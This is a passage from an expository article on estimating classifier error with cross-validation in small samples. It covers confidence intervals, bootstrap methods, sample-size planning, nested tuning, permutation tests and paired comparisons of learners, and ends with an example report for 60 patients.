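One of their two variance estimates is (n − 1)/n times the square of the usual standard error, as Bates and colleagues point out, so the resulting interval is only very slightly narrower than the usual one. By the theorem, the usual interval is right for a different target, the K-fold test error. If an unlucky sample leads to poor classifiers, that error rises along with the cross-validation estimate, so the interval can leave out this variation, which an interval for the expected error has to include.

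The miss rates in the table for the usual interval are therefore about the same as those of this interval when someone uses it for the true error. Bates and colleagues suggest that it may perform poorly there because the large-sample result is a bad approximation with 50 or 90 cases, where the learner may not be stable, or because the difference between the targets may matter.

Other large-sample results concern the expected error. In 2020, Morgane Austern and Wenda Zhou proved one whose variance includes differences between the trained models. Estimating that variance requires running leave-one-out repeatedly on datasets of half the size, which takes too much computing for most learners. In least-squares simulations by Bates and colleagues with 20 inputs and 200 cases, the resulting intervals were about twice as wide as those from nested cross-validation. They were no longer much too wide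 at about 800 cases.

O'Connell and Speiser have since proved that the cross-validation estimate is approximately normal in large samples for a wide range of learners and ways of splitting. This justifies an interval of the usual form, but only if the analyst has a good estimate of the full variance. They also cite a 2025 result by Jing Lei, which shows that the K-fold test error and the expected error coincide under a stability condition. For learners that satisfy the condition, the simple interval would work for both errors. A researcher with 50 cases and thousands of gene measurements has little reason to assume that it holds.

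### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap can imitate drawing new datasets, so it seems a natural way to measure how much an estimate varies between them. The result depends on how much of the procedure the analyst repeats on each bootstrap sample.

*Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* describes the version that needs the least computation, which resamples the held-out predictions without retraining the classifiers. With 1,000 resamples, the 25th and 975th of the sorted error estimates are the ends of a 95% interval. For a single learner, though, resampling the errors as if they were independent gives almost exactly the usual standard error, which omits the covariances between errors.

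The intervals in the ".632 bootstrap" column of the table partly account for training. Efron and Tibshirani's method estimates how much the bootstrap error estimate would change if one case were given slightly more weight in testing and training, and combines these effects across cases into a standard error. The miss rates were 7–9% in all five settings, which suggests the intervals are slightly too wide. They were wider than those from nested cross-validation in four of the five settings, and the estimates at their centres were more biased. For the crime data with 50 cases, the .632 estimate averaged 0.047 when the true value was 0.029.

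Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, draw bootstrap datasets, run cross-validation on each, and use the variation between the results to estimate how much the cross-validation estimate would vary between real datasets. They are estimating the average performance over all training sets of a given size.

Bootstrapping a cross-validation estimate can take a lot of computing time. The estimate may average several hundred random splits, so 1,000 bootstrap datasets would require several hundred thousand trainings. Cai and colleagues avoid this with a random-effects model, which treats each result as the sum of an effect of the dataset and an effect of the split. The analyst needs only the variance of the dataset effect, and doesn't have to average away the split noise in every dataset. For example, with two splits on each of 1,000 datasets, the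 covariance between the two results estimates that variance with 2,000 trainings.

This approach works for almost any measure of performance. Cai and colleagues apply it to the AUC and to the benefit for patients whom a model selects for a treatment. Most of the other methods do not fit this benefit measure because it is not a simple average of errors.

The small sample still limits the bootstrap. Bootstrap datasets contain fewer distinct cases than the original, so a learner may behave as it would with a smaller sample. Copies of one case can also end up in both the training and test parts unless the analyst prevents it. If a sample of 50 patients includes none of a rare type, no bootstrap dataset will include one either.

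### Comparing the methods

Most comparisons of these intervals were made by researchers proposing one of them, and the comparisons covered few settings. Nadeau and Bengio used three kinds of problem with two learners each, Bayle and colleagues used two datasets, and Bates and colleagues used only linear models. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, who were not proposing a method, compared 13 of them on 19 prediction problems with seven learners and eight measures of error. They recorded coverage, width and computing time, and released the better-performing intervals in an R package called mlr3inferr. The interval of Bayle and colleagues also did very well in these experiments, but it was judged on the K-fold test error, which the other methods were not designed to cover.

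There is little evidence on how these methods perform with fewer than 100 cases. Bates and colleagues tested nested cross-validation and the .632 bootstrap intervals with 50 and 90 cases, and nested cross-validation for least squares with as few as 40. Nadeau and Bengio tested their correction and Dietterich's test with 200, 300 and 2,000 cases. A researcher who applies the correction to 40 patients therefore relies on a guess about ρ that Nadeau and Bengio did not check on samples that small, where learners tend to be least stable.

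### What no test can do

Better methods may narrow the remaining gap, but any method that makes no assumptions about the learner is limited. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024) considers tests that treat the learner as a black box, meaning that they can use the results of training it on any data but no theory about how it works. The paper proves that these tests have little power to establish how well a learner does on average over training sets unless data are plentiful. It proves similar limits for comparing two learners.

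Suppose a learner produces a good classifier from most training sets of 50 patients but a useless one from a fifth of them. A researcher whose only set produces a good classifier has no direct evidence that other sets would produce useless ones. Training on subsets of the 50 can show how the learner behaves with fewer patients, but a black-box learner could behave differently with all 50.

A simple valid test divides the data into separate groups, trains the learner on each group, and tests each classifier on one new case. The results are independent, so the number of mistakes is binomial. With training sets of 50, each result uses 51 cases, so 20 results require 1,020. The paper proves that an extremely simple test already has nearly the greatest power possible, so reusing the data more cleverly cannot add much power.

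Assuming a stable learner does not remove the limit, a result the paper calls surprising. This does not conflict with the theorem of Bayle and colleagues, because their interval is for the error of the K classifiers the analyst actually trained. To draw conclusions about the classifiers that other samples would have produced, a researcher needs many more cases or an assumption strong enough to make those classifiers nearly the same.

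## What can be done when only a small sample is available?

No way of splitting the data or averaging the results makes up for having too few cases. A researcher can collect more cases, borrow some from other sites, choose a learner that needs fewer, or ask a question that a small sample is enough to answer. Which of these is worth doing depends on how precise the answer has to be.

### How many test cases a given precision takes

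For a finished classifier and independent test cases, the binomial formula can be turned around to give a sample size. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations to either side of the estimate. If the margin is to be w and the accuracy is p, the number of test cases is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/w².

At 70% accuracy, a margin of 5 points requires 3.84 × 0.21/0.0025, or about 320 cases. A margin of 2 points requires about 2,000.

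| True accuracy | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 2,401 |
| 70% | 81 | 323 | 2,017 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 865 |

Cross-validation usually needs more cases than the binomial formula suggests. In Varoquaux's brain-imaging simulation, the errors of leave-one-out were spread about 1.4 times as widely as the formula predicts, so the same precision would take about twice as many cases. At 70% accuracy, a margin of ±5 points would then take roughly 650 cases.

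Sensitivity is the share of truly diseased patients that a classifier recognises, so only diseased patients count towards the sample size needed to estimate it. In *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models*, Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2012) calculate that 141 diseased patients are needed for a confidence interval 10 points wide if the expected sensitivity is 90%. If a fifth of a hospital's patients have the disease, that means about 700 patients in all. An expected sensitivity of 89% would raise the requirement to 153 diseased patients. Beleites and colleagues conclude that testing a good but imperfect classifier usually takes at least 75 to 100 cases, while studies in their own field, which classifies cells and tissue by how they scatter light, typically have 5 to 25 independent cases per class.

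*confidence-planner* (2023) describes a software package that calculates how many test cases are needed for a given margin of error. For a margin of 5 points at 90% confidence, it gives 271, which matches the binomial formula at 50% accuracy, where the required number is largest. For medical models, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) explains how to calculate the sample size needed to test an existing model on new patients. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) extends such calculations to models that classify patients by whether their risk exceeds a threshold.

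### How many cases to train on

*Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two criteria for choosing the size of a training set. The mean criterion requires models trained on n cases to reach a target performance on average. The assurance criterion requires a large share of those models, typically 80%, to reach the target. Assurance is more useful to someone who will train only one model, because an unlucky training set can produce a poor model even when the average is good.

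Methods for calculating the required sample size disagree widely. For one medical problem with 10 measurements per patient, where 6.3% of patients had the outcome, the recommended sample for logistic regression ranged from 200 to 6,000 patients, depending on the method and the target. Even when the target was the same (predicted risks that are not too extreme), one package gave 940 patients and another gave 3,510. The old rule of thumb, ten patients with the outcome for every measurement, gives about 1,600.

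Machine-learning models needed five to ten times as many cases as logistic regression on average. According to *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025), calculations designed for regression do not apply directly to methods such as random forests. Overestimating the achievable performance also makes the calculated sample size too small.

Another approach is to train on growing subsets of a pilot sample and extrapolate. Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting sample size required for classification performance*, fitted the curve

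accuracy = 1 − a − b × n^c,

where a is the lowest error the learner can reach, and b and the negative number c describe how fast it gets there. In 568 fits to text and signal data, they needed between 80 and 560 labelled cases before the predictions came within about one point of the observed accuracy. But each point on their curves was an average over 100 repetitions, with a test set of at least 1,000 cases. A researcher with 80 cases in total has nothing like that.

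Beleites and colleagues enlarged their samples one cell at a time, up to 25 per class, and estimated the accuracy at each size with 100 runs of 5-fold cross-validation. For one type of breast-cancer cell, the curve of estimated accuracy against sample size rose and fell as single cells were added and looked nothing like the true curve. They recommend choosing the size of the test set first, then using the resulting data to refine the plan for training.

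### Pooling data from several sites

If one hospital cannot recruit 320 patients, several together might. Suppose five hospitals contribute 60 patients each and the classifier is 75% accurate. The binomial standard deviation of the accuracy estimate falls from 5.6 percentage points with one hospital's patients to 2.5 with all 300.

The real gain is smaller if patients at the same hospital tend to be misclassified together. A correlation of only 0.02 between their errors multiplies the variance by 1 + 59 × 0.02, or about 2.2. The standard deviation is then 3.7 points, and the 300 patients give an estimate about as precise as 140 independent patients would. Schnack and Kahn's calculations showed that mixing different kinds of patient can also lower the classifier's accuracy.

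Pooling data from several hospitals can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. If one hospital supplies most of the patients and another most of the healthy people, the classifier can score well by recognising the scanner. Holding out whole hospitals guards against this, because each fold then tests the classifier on a site it has never seen. The same applies to any group of related cases, such as samples from one donor. Beleites and colleagues classified about 2,550 spectra of blood and tumour cells from a handful of donors and laboratory cultures. The classifier recognised 75–91% of the cells in three tumour lines when the folds divided individual spectra, but only 30–38% when they kept each donor or culture together. Guessing among the five classes would give 20%.

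Varoquaux considers pooling worthwhile in brain imaging despite its drawbacks. A marker that works at only one hospital has little clinical value, and Varoquaux cites two studies in which, with many sites, prediction worked as well at new sites as it did for new people at the same site.

### Simpler and more stable learners

A simple learner changes less when a few training cases change, so it loses less accuracy in a small sample, and the usual confidence intervals suit it better. However, its best achievable accuracy is lower. Beleites and colleagues compressed each spectrum to ten numbers before classifying it, because a classifier using the full spectrum would have been unstable with so few cases. In a simulation with 20,000 training spectra per class, the compressed version recognised 72% of one type of tumour cell and the full version recognised 91%. With 20 cells per class, nobody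 can reach that 91%, so little is lost by using the compressed version.

Using fewer measurements and trying fewer settings can also limit how much a mistake in the analysis inflates accuracy. Vabalas and colleagues reproduced a common error by developing classifiers on all 100 cases of pure noise before cross-validating them. The false accuracy rose with the number of candidate measurements. It also rose with the number of settings tried for a support vector machine with a curved boundary, but not for logistic regression.

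### Keeping every choice inside the folds

Tuning on all the data can make a useless learner look good even when the analyst selects measurements correctly. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated datasets of 40 cases, 20 in each class, with 6,000 measurements unrelated to the class. For each of two learners, they tried many settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-validated error.

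Every setting had a true error of 50%, but the lowest cross-validated estimate averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids, which assigns a case to the class with the nearer average profile, and 41.7% for a support vector machine. On 18.5% of the datasets, the tuned shrunken-centroids classifier had an estimated error below 30%. No setting was better than any other, so the search had picked the one whose estimate was lowest by chance.

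The remedy is to repeat the tuning inside every training set, using an inner cross-validation to evaluate each candidate setting. This removed the optimistic bias, but the estimates for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2%, slightly above the true error of 50%. Varma and Simon attribute the excess to training on 39 cases instead of 40, but a classifier trained on noise has an error of 50% at any sample size. A more likely cause is that each class had exactly 20 cases, so leaving one out always left its class in the minority in the training set.

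Vabalas and colleagues found nested cross-validation unbiased on noise at sample sizes from 20 to 1,000. It takes much more computing, though. With 20 settings, 40 outer folds and 10 inner folds, it requires training about 8,000 classifiers, which is practical for simple learners on 40 cases.

Inner tuning covers only the choices a program makes. An analyst who looks at the result, drops two outliers and tries again is also tuning. Varoquaux therefore recommends preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the results. A useful plan names the learner, the candidate settings, the numbers of folds and runs, the rules for excluding cases and the error to be estimated. Some clinical trials go further by hiding some of the labels from the statistician. Neither measure makes the estimate more precise or fixes a poor plan, but both stop the analyst from picking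 the luckiest of several estimates.

Varoquaux thinks testing on several datasets is the only sound approach at typical sample sizes for researchers who develop new methods, and admits that some promising results from earlier work did not carry over to other data.

### Keeping back a test set or using all the cases

Many researchers prefer to set aside part of the sample and use it only for the final test. Brun, Xu and Dougherty (2008), in *Which Is Better*, compared this with training on the whole sample and estimating the error from the same cases. They simulated samples of 200 cases and used four learners: the 3-nearest-neighbour rule, linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, and a kernel classifier. For the hold-out, they usually trained on 100 cases and tested on the other 100. For the full sample, they estimated the error with leave-one-out, 20 runs of 5-fold cross-validation, the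 .632 bootstrap and two smoothed versions of the training error.

A hold-out often gives a better estimate of a worse classifier, so the researchers needed a criterion that covers both. They used the upper bound below which the true error lies with 95% confidence, given the estimate, averaged over up to a million simulated samples. If the true error is roughly normal for a given estimate, the average bound is

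average true error + 1.645 × average spread of the true error among samples with the same estimate.

A larger test set reduces the second term but raises the first, because fewer cases remain for training. The hold-out had the highest bound in every setting, even when its training part varied from 20 to 180 cases. Leave-one-out was generally the worst of the full-sample methods. In a model built from the 295 breast-cancer patients, the average bound was 21.6% for the hold-out and 20.7% for the full sample. The full-sample error was estimated with a smoothed training error instead of cross-validation.

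The result is a good reason to train on all the cases when the analysis is sound. It is less informative about samples of 50, which Brun and colleagues did not simulate because they thought it obvious that nobody should hold out data from a sample that small. An analyst cannot compute these bounds for a real problem, because doing so requires knowing the population.

Holding out a tiny test set gives a noisier accuracy estimate than cross-validation. If a researcher holds out 12 of 60 patients and the classifier is 75% accurate, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is 12.5 percentage points. Cross-validation tests all 60 patients, which would give 5.6 points by the binomial formula, though the actual figure is somewhat higher.

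A test set of 12 untouched patients can still expose a badly flawed analysis. Suppose a researcher selects genes using all of the other 48 patients before cross-validating, and a classifier that only guesses gets an estimated accuracy of 95%. That classifier has a 2% chance of getting at least 10 of the 12 test patients right, while a classifier with a true accuracy of 95% has a 98% chance. The test can distinguish a useless classifier from an excellent one, but not a 65% classifier from a 75% one. It works only if the researcher uses the 12 patients once and has had no contact with their data before. If a team can keep every step of the analysis inside the folds, cross-validation on all 60 patients is a better use of the data. In a long project where many people make informal decisions, setting aside the 12 patients may be worthwhile.

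### Testing whether the accuracy beats chance

Small samples are better suited to a more modest question, whether the measurements carry any information about the labels at all. A permutation test answers it as follows:

1. Run the complete procedure on the real data and record the accuracy, say 72%.
2. Shuffle the labels among the cases, so that each patient keeps their measurements but receives a random diagnosis.
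3. Rerun everything on the shuffled data, including selection, tuning and every run of cross-validation, and record the accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count the shuffled datasets that reached 72% or more, add one, and divide by 1,000.

If 19 shuffled datasets reached 72%, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. When the labels are unrelated to the measurements, the real arrangement is just another random one and has a 2% chance of ranking that high. This reasoning holds at any sample size and requires no formula for the variance of cross-validation.

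The whole analysis has to be rerun on each shuffled dataset. If the analyst mistakenly selected genes using all the cases, the same mistake will inflate the accuracy on the shuffled data, and an accuracy of 85% on the real data will no longer look impressive. Keeping the selected genes and shuffling only before the last step would not reveal this mistake. If each patient has several scans, the shuffle has to move all of a patient's scans together.

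A small p-value does not show that the accuracy is high. With 1,000 cases, a classifier that is right 55% of the time will usually have a p-value below 0.01, but it may still be useless in a clinic. A large p-value is also weak evidence that a learner has found nothing. Even in an independent test on 40 cases, a classifier with a true accuracy of 65% would do significantly better than coin flipping at the 5% level only slightly more than half the time. The test needs a rerun for every shuffle, which may be why, by Varoquaux's rough count, only about 15% of the studies that decode brain activity used one.

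### Comparing two learners on the same folds

Testing two learners on the same cases cancels much of the chance variation they share. Suppose classifier A is right on 80 of 100 cases and B on 74. Both are right on 72 and both are wrong on 18, so A alone is right on 8 and B alone on 2. The standard deviations of the two accuracies are 4.0 and 4.4 points, but that of their difference is only 3.1, because the 90 cases on which the classifiers agree cancel out. It would be 5.9 points if each classifier had its own 100 cases. Even with the pairing, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur 11% of the time if the classifiers were equally good.

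When comparing two learners by cross-validation, the analyst should give both the same partition in every run. Both then train on the same cases as well as being tested on the same cases, so an unrepresentative training set handicaps both. Beleites and colleagues calculate that, without pairing, showing an improvement in sensitivity from 75% to 90% takes at least 100 test cases for each classifier. If earlier researchers tested the old classifier on only 25, the chance of showing the improvement cannot exceed 62%, however many cases are used to test the new one.

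The error bar on the difference can fail even when the error bars on both learners are sound. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, showed this for the interval they had helped to develop for stable learners in 2020. The interval is valid if the ratio

n × γ/σ²

shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Here γ measures how much the loss on a new case changes when one training case is replaced, and σ² how much the loss varies from one test case to another. In a comparison, the loss is the difference between the two learners' losses.

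They studied the Lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty that sets some weights to exactly zero. For a single Lasso fit, σ² stays roughly constant while γ falls quickly, so the ratio goes to zero. They then compared two Lasso fits with slightly different penalties. The two models become almost identical as n grows, so σ² falls like 1/n² or faster. But γ falls no faster than 1/n^2.5, so the ratio grows at least like √n and the problem gets worse with more data.

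The problem comes from inputs that have no real effect. Their weights lie close to the threshold at which the penalty sets them to zero, so changing one training case can make a weight zero in one model but not in the other. In simulations with ten inputs, six of them irrelevant, the intervals for the difference were too narrow even with very large samples. Ridge regression, which shrinks weights without setting any to zero, did not have this problem.

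Bayle and colleagues also suggest computing a 97.5% interval for each learner and taking the smallest and largest differences that the two intervals allow. In large samples, the resulting interval covers the true difference at least 95% of the time, provided each separate interval is valid. Because this method doesn't account for both learners being tested on the same cases, the interval in the example with 100 cases would extend about 19 points to either side, compared with 6 for the paired interval. It is still the safer choice when someone compares two settings of the same learner and cannot check whether the comparison is stable.

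### What to report for 60 cases

A report should let the reader tell apart the estimate, its uncertainty and the noise from splitting. The following example uses invented figures of realistic size:

> The sample is 60 patients from one hospital, 24 of whom relapsed, so a rule that always predicts recovery would be wrong for 40% of them. The learner is logistic regression with a ridge penalty on six measurements, which we chose before seeing any outcomes. An inner cross-validation in each training set chose the size of the penalty. We tried no other learner. Twenty runs of 5-fold cross-validation gave an average error of 28%, which is probably slightly too high for a classifier trained on all 60 patients, because the classifiers in these runs were trained on only 48. The 90% confidence interval for the true error of the classifier trained on all 60 patients is 15% to 41%. We calculated it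 with the nested method of Bates and colleagues, using 200 random partitions. The standard deviation between the 20 runs was 2.5 points, which measures how much the estimate depends on the partition of these 60 patients and does not include the effect of having recruited these patients and not others. A permutation test that repeated the complete procedure on 999 shuffles of the outcomes gave a p-value of 0.02.

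The interval includes 40%, the error of the trivial rule that always predicts recovery, although the permutation test is significant. Both can be true because the permutation test compares the classifier with learners that fit noise, which typically do worse than the trivial rule. The measurements probably carry some information, but the sample is too small to show that the classifier beats the trivial rule.

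The interval's width comes from the usual standard error of 5.8 points, which the nested method multiplied by 1.4 in this example. If the analysts had treated the 20 runs as independent, they would have divided 2.5 by √20 and reported an interval of 27% to 29%.
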